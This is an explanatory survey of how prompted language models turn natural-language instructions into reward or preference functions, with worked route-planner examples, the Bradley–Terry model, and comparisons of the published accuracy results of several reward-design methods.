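# Learning Preferences from Instructions with Prompted Language Models, and the Problem of Choosing What to Ask

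## What does it mean to learn a preference from an instruction?

Suppose a traveller tells a route planner that they want a safe, scenic drive and care moderately about speed. The planner's search algorithm compares routes by their scores, so something must first turn those words into numbers. Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with this step. Since about 2023, researchers have often used large language models for it, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can answer in ordinary language. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025) built a route planner of this sort in *MAPLE*, from which this example is taken. They criticise earlier systems for burdening their users, because those systems have no systematic way of deciding what to ask.

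The traveller's sentence is an instruction, which is a statement of what a person wants, given in their own words and not in answer to a specific question. The drive is a trajectory, a complete record of one stretch of behaviour. A single movement of a robot arm is also a trajectory. A preference function gives each trajectory a number for how well it suits this person. Suppose the planner rates every route from 0 to 1 for safety, scenery and speed, and the instruction becomes weights of 1, 1 and 0.5. A coast road with ratings of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4 then scores 0.8 + 0.9 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 1.9. A motorway with ratings of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 scores 1.55, so the planner picks the coast road.

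A reward function computes the number that a learning or planning system tries to maximise. The planner can use the traveller's preference function directly as its reward function, and much of the literature treats the two as the same. They can differ, though, as in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), where a programmer has already written a reward for completing the task and a language model adds one for the user's preference.

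Learning a preference also takes more than carrying out an order. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) uses the request "I'd like the JetBlue flight". A system can follow this instruction by booking the flight, but to learn a preference it has to work out what the request implies for the next trip, when the flights on offer are different. The traveller may like JetBlue, or they may like expensive flights and this one happened to be expensive. They named the airline and not the price, which is evidence that they like JetBlue.

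To study how preferences can be learned from instructions, Lin and colleagues had pairs of online workers play a flight-booking game. One player had a hidden set of eight weights on flight features and described the flight they wanted. The other had to book the flight that best matched those weights from new sets of three, and earned more for doing so without further help. Even when some players tried to describe their preferences as fully as they could, the trade-offs between features remained ambiguous.

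### Demonstrations and comparisons

Before language models, evidence about preferences came mostly from behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person demonstrates a task and an algorithm looks for a reward function that explains what they did. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommended this for tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down exactly how a driver trades one aim against another. But many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, a problem that Ng and Russell called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). For example, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, so the algorithm needs a further rule for choosing among the candidates.

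Demonstrations also require a person who can give them. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that people struggle to demonstrate the motion of a robot arm with many joints or an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and struggle just as much to assign a numerical reward to an action. People find it easier to choose between two finished examples.

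That choice is a pairwise comparison, one form of query (a question the system asks the person). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. People took three to five seconds on average to answer, but each task needed several hundred to several thousand answers, or between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

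To get from answers to a preference function, a learner needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo published it in 1928 in work on chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, recount. For two trajectories A and B, with ω as the preference function, the probability that the person picks A is

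$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\omega(A)}}{e^{\beta\,\omega(A)} + e^{\beta\,\omega(B)}}$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters. The number β, which is zero or larger, sets how reliably the person picks the option with the higher score. The coast road scores 0.35 higher than the motorway. With β at 0, the traveller chooses the coast road 50% of the time, with β at 1, 59% of the time, and with β at 5, 85% of the time.

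A learner uses the formula in reverse, to infer the weights from a choice. Suppose the traveller's weights are either 1, 1 and 0.5 or 1, 0.5 and 1, and the planner gives each set a probability of 50%. Under the second set, the motorway scores 1.9 and the coast 1.65, so with β at 5 the traveller would pick the coast only 22% of the time, compared with 85% under the first set. If the traveller does pick the coast, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first set from 50% to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.22), or about 79%. The revised probabilities are called the posterior, and each further answer revises them again.

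This simplicity limits the model. If someone prefers A to B at odds of 2 to 1, and B to C at 3 to 1, the model requires odds of 6 to 1 for A over C, so it cannot represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also implies that people almost never make mistakes when the gap between two options is wide enough. Christiano and colleagues did not expect this of their human raters, so they assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random.

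A bigger worry is that a choice between two options gives at most one bit of information. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) calls comparison-based learning very inefficient because it tries to recover a continuous, high-dimensional function from binary answers. Returning to demonstrations wasn't easy either, because good ones are hard to get in robotics.

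### Why language looked attractive

The traveller's one sentence gives information about three weights at once. It also saves them from writing a reward function or labelling a lot of data, which *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes as the standard ways of specifying behaviour. The paper's example is an agent that negotiates on someone's behalf. A new employee might want the agent to be "versatile" so that relations with the company stay friendly, and there is no obvious formula for versatility. Labelled examples can capture it, but they are expensive to collect, and the next user with a different aim has to collect new ones.

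Experts find reward functions hard to write as well. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of researchers and practitioners in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error to earn a higher reward. In the survey, 92% said they also designed the rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were less than optimal. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) adds that language and rewards suit each other because people tend to describe outcomes, such as a robot standing up, rather than the torque on its hip motor, and reward functions describe outcomes too.

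Prompting made the idea practical. A prompt is the text that a language model receives as input, and prompting-based preference learning puts the person's instruction into that text without retraining the model. The prompt usually contains more than the instruction. Kwon and colleagues combine a description of the task, the user's account of what they want, a written record of what the agent has just done, and a question about whether the behaviour meets the user's objective. A small program converts the model's reply into a 1 or a 0, and the agent trains on that number as its reward.

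The question in that prompt goes to the language model, so it is not a query in the sense used above. The user writes once, before training begins, and nobody asks them anything afterwards. Kwon and colleagues were unsure how much work on the prompt a model would need to reliably infer what a user meant.

### Two axes of task elicitation

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, offer a way of comparing all these methods. They treat each one as a procedure for getting a specification *s* out of a person whose real preferences are *f*. A learner turns *s* into a predictor, written *f̂*(*s*), and a good procedure keeps the following quantity low on average across people:

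$$a \cdot C(s) + b \cdot A\big(f, \hat{f}(s)\big)$$

*C* is the specification cost, the time and mental effort the person spends. The number of words typed might serve as a proxy for it. *A* is the distance between the predictor's choices and the ones the person would have made. The constants *a* and *b* set how much effort a given gain in accuracy is worth, and the right definitions of cost and distance depend on the task. In their experiments, Li and colleagues avoid having to choose *a* and *b* by giving everyone five minutes and comparing accuracy.

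Methods differ in two ways. A passive method expects the person to supply the whole specification at once, while an interactive method can change its next query based on earlier answers. An example-based method has the person label examples, while a free-form method accepts almost anything they can put into words.

| | Passive | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Example-based** | Supervised learning | Active learning |
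| **Free-form** | Prompting | Generative active task elicitation |

In supervised learning, a person labels a set of examples and a model trains on them. Li and colleagues also include methods in which people pick the better of two outputs, provided the system does not choose pairs based on earlier answers. In active learning, the algorithm starts with a pool of unlabelled examples, picks the one whose label would be most informative, has the person label it, and repeats. The comparison method of Sadigh and colleagues is a form of active learning, since it chooses each query to rule out as much of the space of candidate reward functions as possible.

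Prompting is free-form but passive. The traveller can mention anything, including things no designer thought of, but the planner asks no questions. If the traveller forgets to say that the car is electric and will need charging on the way, the planner won't account for it. Li and colleagues write that in all three established approaches "the burden typically falls upon the user" to make the specification complete, and that users must put vague preferences into words and foresee odd cases to do this well. They propose the remaining combination, free-form and interactive, in which a language model interviews the user.

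### The criticism and its targets

*MAPLE* (Mahmud and colleagues, AAAI conference, AI alignment track, April 2025) cites two works from 2023 in its introduction as examples of learning preferences from instructions by prompting. In the robot system of Yu and colleagues, a language model sets the weights and parameters of ready-made reward terms. In *Eureka*, a language model writes whole reward functions as code, and a search improves them. Mahmud and colleagues write that such methods "often require significant computational resources and taxing human supervision" because "they lack a systematic querying approach".

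Of the two complaints, the one about computation applies more to *Eureka* than to Yu and colleagues' method. For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches, each with five rounds of 16 candidate reward functions. That makes 400 candidates per task, and scoring each one means training a simulated robot on it. Yu and colleagues instead pass a single reward function to an optimiser that works out the robot's motion in real time, so a user can watch and comment.

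With human supervision it is nearly the other way round. Yu and colleagues wrote a template by hand for each type of robot, and their users correct the robot's behaviour through successive instructions. Getting a simulated four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk took four instructions, each written after seeing what the last one had produced. Ma and colleagues set out to automate the trial and error "without human supervision". Their main experiments use a measure of task success supplied with the benchmark, and people comment on the robot's behaviour only in a separate test. Mahmud and colleagues seem to concede the difference later in *MAPLE*, where they say that these methods either have no systematic way of acquiring human feedback or rely on evolutionary search that needs a lot of data. In their abstract, they also criticise existing methods in general for poor interpretability.

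The diagnosis is more plausible for the human burden than for the computation. *Eureka* trains so many robots because it tests rewards by trying them out, and asking a person better questions would not obviously remove those runs. The missing questions are easier to see in the moonwalk case, where the system never asks anything. The user speaks four times, which makes the exchange an awkward fit for the passive column, but has to notice what is wrong with the motion and think of what to say about it. A querying strategy, a stated rule for choosing the next query and deciding when to stop, would do part of that work.

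## How does a prompted language model turn an instruction into a preference function?

Researchers have four main ways of using a language model to turn an instruction into a numerical reward. The model can score behaviour directly, set targets inside a reward function that engineers have already written, write the reward function as a program, or state how much each feature matters. A separate algorithm then looks for the behaviour with the highest reward.

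### The model as judge

In Kwon and colleagues' design, the preference function exists only in the yes-or-no answers that the language model, OpenAI's GPT-3, gives during training.

Their negotiation task shows the whole cycle. An agent called Alice has to divide some books, hats and balls with a partner called Bob, and each item is worth a different number of points to each of them. Suppose the user wants Alice to be stubborn. The user's part of the prompt consists of three sample negotiations, each with a yes or no for whether Alice was stubborn and a short explanation. Training then repeats these steps:

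1. Alice negotiates with Bob, for up to 100 moves.
2. A program written for this task turns the moves and the outcome into text, and adds them to the prompt after the task description and the user's examples.
3. GPT-3 answers the question of whether Alice negotiated in the user's style.
4. A second program searches the answer for "Yes" or "No" and returns 1 or 0. If it finds neither, training skips this negotiation.
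5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts Alice so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.

The user never has to define "stubborn". Kwon and colleagues defined it as Alice repeating the same proposal, but they used this definition only to check the results and left it out of the prompt. In a pilot study, ten people each chose one of four listed styles or came up with their own, picked three negotiations from a list of ten as good or bad examples of it, and explained each choice. For well-known concepts, a description can replace the examples. In a set of small two-player games, Kwon and colleagues asked the model which outcomes were, for instance, "Pareto-optimal", meaning neither player could do better without the other doing worse.

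The explanations provide much of the information. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. A user might want to reject any offer below 30%. If the only example in the prompt is a rejected offer of 20%, the user's threshold could be 30%, 60% or anything else above 20%, but a sentence of explanation narrows this down. When Kwon and colleagues removed the explanation from a single-example prompt, the accuracy of the model's labels fell by 32% on average.

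A judge of this kind gives a coarse preference function. Every negotiation that passes scores 1, so the Bradley–Terry model would give each of any two passing negotiations a 50% chance of being preferred, even if one is far more stubborn than the other. Kwon and colleagues suggest a graded reward based on the probabilities that the language model assigns to each word of its reply, but they did not build one. The design also needs an answer from the language model for every episode that the agent learns from. To limit the number of requests, they saved the answers in advance for the Ultimatum Game and the two-player games, and queried the language model during training only in the negotiation task.

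### The model as translator

Yu and colleagues use the language model before the robot moves, and don't need it again until the user says something new. Their engineers write the reward function in advance as a sum of penalties, and the model fills in its numbers:

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_{i=0}^{M} w_i \cdot n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Here *s* is the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and *a* is the robot's action. Each *r* is a residual, the gap between some quantity and its target, and *ψ* holds the parameters of that residual, such as the target itself. The function *n* turns the gap into a penalty that is smallest when the gap is zero. The nonnegative weight *w* sets how much that penalty counts. Because of the minus sign, the best reward is zero, which the robot gets by meeting every target.

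For the height of the robot's body, the residual is *h* − *ψ*, where *h* is the current height and *ψ* is the desired height. One of the test instructions was "Make the robot stand upright on two back feet like a human." The prompt gives the height of this robot's torso as about 0.3 metres on four feet and 0.65 metres on two, so a sensible value for *ψ* is 0.65. On all fours, the residual is −0.35. If the weight is 1 and the penalty is the absolute value of the residual, the height term contributes −0.35 to the reward. If the robot rises to 0.5 metres, the term improves to −0.15.

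Standing upright also means tilting the torso by 90 degrees, or 1.57 radians. The default weight on that term is 0.6, so a robot on all fours loses another 0.6 × 1.57 = 0.94, for a total of −1.29. Yu and colleagues use the absolute size of the gap in their main text, as here, but square it in their appendix. Squaring makes large gaps count for relatively more and satisfies their requirement that the penalty be smooth at zero.

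GPT-4 produces the numbers for the reward in two calls. The first prompt contains the user's instruction and a template with gaps for the torso's height and tilt, the robot's direction and speed, and the position and rhythm of each foot. The model returns a completed description in plain English. The second prompt contains this description, a list of functions that set the terms of the reward, one sample answer, and rules such as a ban on inventing new functions. The model returns a few lines of code that call those functions. The sample answer shows the format but does not solve any of the test tasks.

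The method includes an intermediate description because the model often left out steps without it. When asked to open a drawer, the model tended to reward the drawer being open but not bringing the hand near the handle. For "Turn on the faucet", the one-stage version produced a single term for the position of the tap, while the two-stage version also rewarded keeping the palm close to the tap.

A planner then chooses the robot's actions using a method called model predictive control. At each step, it uses a simulation to find the short sequence of actions that would produce the most reward. The robot carries out the first action, and the planner repeats the search from the robot's new position.

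In practice, the language model has much more control over the parameters than over the weights, although Yu and colleagues describe it as setting both. None of the functions listed in their prompts takes a weight as an input. According to their appendix, the model can adjust targets and can switch a term off by setting its weight to zero. The engineers chose the default weights so that the terms would be roughly equal in size. A user can therefore get the robot to stand at the right height, but has no obvious way to make the reward count height twice as much as tilt. For a real robot arm, the engineers also added a term for slow, steady movement, because the planner had found motions that the hardware could not perform.

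### The model as programmer

Ma and colleagues have GPT-4 write the whole reward function in Python, without ready-made terms. The prompt contains a one-line description of the task, such as making a humanoid robot run as fast as possible, and source code from the simulator. A script cuts this code down to the part that defines the quantities the reward function can use, such as the torso's position or each joint's speed, and removes any existing reward. The prompt also includes general advice on writing rewards and requires the function to return both the total reward and its individual components.

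The method also relies on the benchmark's measure of task success, which they call the fitness function *F*. For opening a cabinet, *F* is 1 if the door has moved past a set point and 0 otherwise. For an ant-shaped robot that should run, *F* is the distance it has gained. If *A*(*R*) stands for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that a robot learns when it trains on reward *R*, the aim is to find the *R* with the highest *F*(*A*(*R*)). The search goes as follows:

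1. Request 16 reward functions, *R*₁ to *R*₁₆, from the language model with the same prompt.
2. Train a simulated robot on each one that runs without errors, and compute its fitness, *F*(*A*(*R*ₖ)).
3. Select the reward function with the highest fitness in this round. If it beats the best of all earlier rounds, save it as the new overall best.
4. Write a "reward reflection", a text that lists how each component of the selected reward, and the fitness itself, changed during training.
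5. Add the selected reward function and its reflection to the prompt, in place of those from the previous round.
6. Return to step 1. After five rounds, output the overall best.

Some sampled programs crash, but drawing 16 at once makes it likely that at least one will run. If each program had an independent 50% chance of crashing, the chance that all 16 would crash would be about 1 in 65,000. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 samples ran.

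The reflection shows where a reward went wrong, which a single fitness score can't do. In one search for the running humanoid, the selected reward had components for speed and upright posture. During training, the speed component rose from about 1 to over 200, while posture stayed close to 3.3. Under the prompt's guidelines, a component that barely changes probably needs rescaling, rewriting or removing, and one much larger than the others needs rescaling. The model's next program rescaled both and added a penalty for effort, and fitness rose from 3.79 to 4.37. Without reflections, fitness on a group of nine tasks was 29% lower on average.

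Ma and colleagues aim to find a reward that is easier to learn from than a true objective that already exists. The fitness function, which scores how well a task went, is therefore available before the language model writes anything. For these tasks it is most of the preference function, and the model finds a good way to train for it. The system has to learn what somebody wants only in a separate version, where a person's comments replace the automatic reflection and the model writes one program per round.

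Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, also have GPT-4 write reward programs, but without a fitness function to choose among them. An expert first describes the environment as a set of Python classes, in which, for example, a robot has a gripper and joints, and a cube has a position and a speed. The prompt combines this description with the instruction, some mathematical functions and a list of typical components of a reward for handling objects, such as the distance from the gripper to the object. A search program can also add an example to the prompt by finding the most similar instruction in a library and including it with its reward code. *DrS* (2024), which learns rewards from related training tasks, says that *Text2Reward* assumes access to two things, this library and the task's source code.

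If the generated program crashes, the model is given the error message and corrects the program, repeating this until it runs. These corrections cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero. A robot then trains on the reward, and the user can watch a video of the result and comment on it. The next prompt contains the old program, a description of what happened in training and the user's comment.

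One sample shows how much the model adds to an instruction. For "Pick up cube A and lift it up by 0.2 meters", and with no example in the prompt, GPT-4 wrote a reward with these main parts:

- minus 0.4 times the distance between the gripper and the cube
- plus 0.2 if the robot has grasped the cube
- minus 0.4 times the gap between the cube's height and the goal
- minus 0.01 times the size of the robot's action.

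Given an example from the library, the model wrote a quite different program for the same sentence, with a bonus of 5 for success and other formulas for distance. Nobody who asks for a cube to go up by 0.2 metres has a preference about 0.4 versus 0.2. Most of these numbers are reward shaping, which gives the robot credit for progress so that it doesn't have to find the complete solution by chance. They make it risky to read the program as a statement of what the user wants, because the code doesn't separate the user's aims from the aids to learning.

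Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, test revised reward programs without training a robot on each one. They train a robot with the first program, keep its successful and failed trajectories, and score these with each revised program. A good program should give every success a higher average reward per step than every failure. (They use the average because failed attempts often last longer and could collect more reward in total.) They accept a program if enough successes pass this test, and otherwise send it back to the model. This pairwise comparison needs no person, because task success determines which trajectory should score higher. It can reject a reward that ranks failure above success, but it can't tell which of two successful trajectories a user would prefer.

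### The model as a direct source of weights

In the simplest design, engineers choose a list of features and a way to measure each one, and the language model directly outputs a weight for each feature. *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) does this for a simulated robot that searches a house for an object. Its prompt to ChatGPT contains the task, a definition of each objective, six examples from six human experts that each pair an instruction with weights, and the user's instruction. The model reasons step by step before it answers.

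For the traveller who wants a safe, scenic drive, such a prompt could read:

```
Task: choose a driving route.
The score of a route is a weighted sum of three features,
each rated from 0 to 1: safety, scenery, speed.
```

Example instruction: "I'm late for work, take the quickest way."
Example weights: safety 0.4, scenery 0, speed 1

Instruction: "I want a safe, scenic drive and I care
moderately about speed."
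Give one weight from 0 to 1 for each feature.
```

A plausible output is "safety 1, scenery 1, speed 0.5", the weights that put the coast road ahead of the motorway by 1.9 to 1.55. The word "moderately" does not fix the speed weight at 0.5, and another model, or the same model on a second try, might output 0.7. That would not change the ranking of these two roads, because the coast road wins for any speed weight below 1.2. If two roads were closer in safety and scenery, the same difference could change which one ranks higher.

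The scale of the weights also matters. Hwang and colleagues require the weights to add up to 1, which would turn 1, 1 and 0.5 into 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The ranking of the roads stays the same, but the gap between their scores shrinks from 0.35 to 0.14. With β at 5, the probability under the Bradley–Terry model that the traveller chooses the coast road then falls from 85% to 67%. This makes no difference to a planner that only has to find the best route, but it does affect a system that goes on to learn from comparisons.

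A route planner can search for the best route with any weights, but a robot normally has to train on a particular reward. Hwang and colleagues train one policy on many sets of weights so that they don't have to retrain it for each user. At the start of each training episode, their program draws a random set of weights, computes the reward from them, and passes them to the policy as an input. The policy learns to behave differently depending on the weights it receives. After training, they freeze the policy, and a new user needs only a new set of weights. For example, if the weights are for time, exploration and safety, a user who wants the robot to be quiet because a child is asleep might get 0, 0.3 and 0.7, while a user in a hurry might get 1, 0 and 0.

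*Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) combines prompted weights with a loop like that of Ma and colleagues. A user gives an instruction such as "drive as fast as possible without going off track", the model proposes weights, an agent trains on them, and the model revises them using a summary of the agent's performance. After five rounds, the loop returns the weights and the trained agent. Repeating the process helps because the effect of a weight depends on how the agent learns, which a single request can't account for. For example, a penalty for leaving the track may look large but still be too small to keep the car on it.

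Preference weights can also be translated into instructions. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), the agent is a language model, and the weights are written into its prompt in words, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". A fixed text explains each objective, with an instruction to favour the higher-weighted one when they conflict. As with the household robot, the weights vary from one training example to the next.

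### Rules in words

Some systems have the model express the preference as a sentence or label, which is then converted into a number. In the two-player games of Kwon and colleagues, the prompt ended with the start of a definition, such as "Total welfare is". The model completed the definition and then picked the outcomes that qualified. It defined total welfare, equality and Pareto-optimality correctly. Its definition of Rawlsian fairness, which here means maximising the worse-off player's reward, was only partly right. It described the least a player could get if the other player maximised their own reward. Anyone reading the definition can catch this mistake before training starts. But a correct definition did not guarantee correct answers, because the model sometimes misapplied it.

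*PREDILECT* (2024) has the model return short labels instead of full sentences. A person chooses between two clips of a robot and can comment on the choice. The prompt contains the choice, the comment and a list of features, such as the robot's speed and its distance from people. The model returns the features that the comment refers to, each with a label for whether the person thought the robot did well on it. If someone writes that the robot they chose came less close to hitting something, the model should return the distance feature with a positive label. The person never sees the list, so it doesn't influence what they write about, but the model can't label a complaint about a feature that isn't on the list.

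### How the designs compare

| | Judge | Translator | Programmer | Direct weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main examples** | Kwon and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Ma and colleagues; Xie and colleagues | Hwang and colleagues |
| **What engineers supply** | Programs that turn behaviour into text and answers into 1 or 0 | Template, reward terms and default weights | Code or a class description of the environment; for Ma and colleagues, also a fitness function | List of features, a measure for each, sample weights |
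| **What the model returns** | A yes or no for each episode | Targets for the reward terms | A reward program | One number per feature |
| **What optimises it** | Reinforcement learning | A real-time planner | Reinforcement learning | A policy trained in advance for many weights |
| **What a person can read** | Single verdicts | The completed template and the targets | The program | The weights |
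| **Where a person can step in** | Before training | After watching any motion | Between rounds of training | Before the robot acts |

In all four designs, engineers decide what the preference can be about. The judge has the widest range, since it can respond to anything in the text record, but somebody had to write the program that produces the record. Ma and colleagues forbid the model to use any quantity that the simulator doesn't already provide. If no variable measures scenery, no reward program can favour a scenic route. Mahmud and colleagues criticize reward programs for this limitation, and add that such programs struggle with behaviour that only makes sense over a stretch of time. Their own system, which relies on prompted weights, has a similar problem. They treat instructions that go beyond its list of concepts as outside the scope of the paper, although they suggest several ways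 to extend the list.

Being able to read a preference function is also less help than it seems. In one of the searches of Ma and colleagues, a robot hand had to turn an object to a target position, and the model added what it described as a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The penalty applies above a speed of 5 and equals

$$e^{-10(\text{speed} - 5)}$$

The penalty is close to 1 when the speed is just above 5, but it drops to 0.007 at 5.5 and practically vanishes at higher speeds, so the object can spin very fast with almost no penalty. The code is short and has comments, but it does nearly the opposite of what they describe. Fitness still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, so the automatic search had no basis for flagging the error. A user without programming experience would have little chance of finding it.

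Weights are much easier to check. A traveller who asks for a scenic drive and sees "scenery 0" will notice the mistake at once. But the preference function also depends on how each feature is measured. If the planner's data label a road as scenic because it passes a famous factory, a scenery weight of 1 will look right, but the planner will send the traveller past the factory. The completed template of Yu and colleagues is perhaps the best compromise for a non-expert, because it describes the intended motion in English and in metres and degrees, although it omits the default weights.

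The designs also differ in what happens when a user is unhappy with the result. In their table comparing earlier methods, Sun and colleagues list the system of Yu and colleagues as having no human feedback. This fits the system's single pass from instruction to reward, but not the moonwalk, where the user kept correcting the robot. Xie and colleagues go further and ask the user for a comment after each round of training. The request is open-ended, so the user still has to work out what went wrong and which detail the robot's designers need to know.

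None of the published prompts for the translator and programmer designs lets the language model reply with a question for the user. Yu and colleagues instead instruct the model, "If you are not sure about the value, just use your best judgement." The model returns a complete set of numbers even when the instruction is unclear, and a guess looks the same as a value that the user clearly asked for. Prompted weights partly address this problem because it is easy to request them many times and measure how far the answers spread. Mahmud and colleagues use this method when they choose what to ask.

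## How accurate are preferences inferred from instructions alone?

Suppose the planner reads the traveller's instruction, takes the coast road and gets the car to its destination safely. Safe arrival is one standard of success that anyone could have set beforehand, but it doesn't show that the traveller would have picked the coast road over the motorway. Finding that out requires offering the traveller both roads and comparing their choice with the planner's.

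The best-known figures measure success on tasks that already had a scoring rule, such as whether a robot lifted an object high enough. Fewer studies measure agreement with a particular person's choices, and their results are much less impressive. Researchers report both kinds of result as accuracy, which makes them easy to confuse.

Some experiments fall in between, because the researchers know the user's preferences exactly. In the flight-booking game of Lin and colleagues, real people wrote the descriptions, but the game assigned them their weights. Researchers can therefore check the inferred weights against the true ones. Assigning the weights also avoids the problem that real users may not know their own.

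### Early results

Kwon and colleagues tested their GPT-3 judge mainly on invented users. In the Ultimatum Game, one user rejects any offer below 30% of the money, another rejects any offer below 60%, and a third rejects anything except an equal split. The researchers kept each rule out of the prompt and counted how often GPT-3's labels agreed with it. They then checked whether agents trained on those labels followed the rule.

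| Task | GPT-3's labels | Baseline's labels | Agent trained with GPT-3 | Agent trained with baseline | Agent trained on the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ultimatum Game** | 91% | 67% | 90% | 67% | 100% |
| **Two-player games** | 61% | 19% | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| **Negotiation** | 90% | 50% | 80% | 33% | 84% |

In the two-player games, the baseline is GPT-3 prompted without the user's objective. In the other tasks, it is a conventional classifier trained on the same few examples as GPT-3, but without the explanations. Given ten examples of the Ultimatum Game, the classifier did about as well as GPT-3. In the negotiation task, it would have needed hundreds more examples to match GPT-3. The language model's main advantage was therefore that people had to label less data.

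Fairly accurate labels can also be useless as a reward. One of the negotiation styles was "versatile", meaning that Alice never makes the same proposal twice. About 70% of the negotiations were not versatile, and the classifier answered "no" 96% of the time. Its labels were about as accurate as GPT-3's, but an agent learns little when almost every negotiation is labeled "no", and the agent trained on these labels did much worse.

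GPT-3's training data may have included famous two-player games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, along with their usual payoffs. When Kwon and colleagues shuffled the payoffs among the outcomes, the benefit of stating the objective fell from 48% to 36%, so some of the original accuracy may have come from recognising the game.

Only the pilot study involved real users. Its ten participants rated how well two agents matched their chosen styles, from 1 to 5. The agent trained on their examples averaged 3.72, and the one trained with the yes and no labels swapped averaged 1.56. GPT-3 could evidently tell a style from its opposite, but an agent that does the opposite of what the user wants is easy to beat. The study can't show how close the better agent came to the best one for each user.

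Yu and colleagues tested their system on 17 tasks, nine for a four-legged robot and eight for a robot arm with a dexterous hand. They defined the expected behaviour for each task in advance. For example, "It's early in the morning, make the robot head towards the sun" required the robot to face east, and an instruction to lift an object to 0.5 metres required the object to stay above 0.4 metres for one second. GPT-4 wrote ten sets of reward code per task, and the researchers ran each set 50 times. The system handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a baseline in which the language model combines ready-made robot skills.

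These tasks test whether the model understands English and knows how robots move. They involve hardly any differences between people, because everyone agrees on where the sun rises. Yu and colleagues say their system would struggle with "walk gracefully", since it is hard to put into words what counts as graceful. Two users could also easily disagree about it. The pass rate they report counts a task as solved if the best of several generated programs solves it. Outside an experiment, the user would have to watch the results and choose the best one.

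### Why *Eureka*'s figure measures something else

Ma and colleagues report the most striking number of the three. Across 29 simulated environments with ten kinds of robot, they write that their rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. (The 83% appears to include ties. Their detailed results have the system matching or beating the experts on all nine tasks in one benchmark and on 15 of 20 in the other, which makes 24 of 29.)

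The researchers judged these rewards on the same fitness function that had guided the search. The 83% therefore shows that GPT-4 can write a reward that trains a robot to do well on a known measure, often better than an expert's reward does. It shows almost nothing about whether GPT-4 could have inferred what somebody wanted from the one-line task description, because the fitness function already defined success.

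Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the fitness function "may not fully align with human intent", and one of their experiments supports this. They trained one simulated humanoid to run using the best reward from the automatic search, and another using rewards that GPT-4 revised in response to a person's written comments. Twenty people who had not taken part watched videos of both. A large majority preferred the second humanoid, which had a safer and more stable gait, even though it ran a little slower and the task description had asked it to run as fast as possible.

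### The same methods on gaits described in words

Those results date from 2022 and 2023, and language models have improved greatly since. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) reran several of the methods with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is far stronger than GPT-4 but no longer the newest model. They chose behaviours that are easier to recognise than to write as a formula, and gave every method the same description in words.

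Three of the behaviours are gaits for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together. In a pace, the legs on the same side move together. A canter has three beats: one hind leg, then the other hind leg with the diagonal foreleg, then the remaining foreleg. The other two are a sideways crawl like a crab's and a forward creep like a spider's, both for a simpler simulated robot. The table shows how closely each trained robot's movement matched the target, as computed from the simulator.

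| Behaviour | Ma and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Sadikoglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trot** | 79.6% | 78.1% | 9.8% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| **Canter** | 0.8% | 67.8% | 1.4% | 19.1% | 70.5% |
| **Crab crawl** | 1.8% | 65.2% | 32.3% | 1.4% | 47.7% |
| **Spider creep** | 1.0% | 15.9% | 35.0% | 12.6% | 35.5% |

The percentages are comparable within a row but not between rows. The score for a trot multiplies four components: staying upright, keeping to the commanded speed, coordinating the legs and moving smoothly. A robot with 0.95 on each would get 0.95⁴, or 81%. The score for a canter is the share of the robot's gait cycles that follow the three-beat pattern, reduced if the robot falls. *Eureka*'s scores of 79.6% for the trot and 0.8% for the canter therefore don't measure how much worse it was at cantering, though the 0.8% does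 mean that the robot hardly ever cantered. The task was possible, since Xie and colleagues' method reached 67.8% with the same words and the same language model.

The instruction for the canter was also specific, listing the three beats in order. The failure therefore came somewhere between the user's description and the trained robot. Sadikoglu and colleagues describe how this can happen with a trot. A robot can earn a high reward for moving forward by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging its back ones.

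In the crab crawl task, the robot must move sideways with "coordinated leg movements" while keeping its body low and stable, but the instruction doesn't specify which legs should move together. The scoring program requires the two legs on each side to move as a pair. A robot that moved sideways in some other orderly pattern would have followed the instruction and still lost marks, so the score partly measures whether the method happened to match the researchers' idea of how a crab moves.

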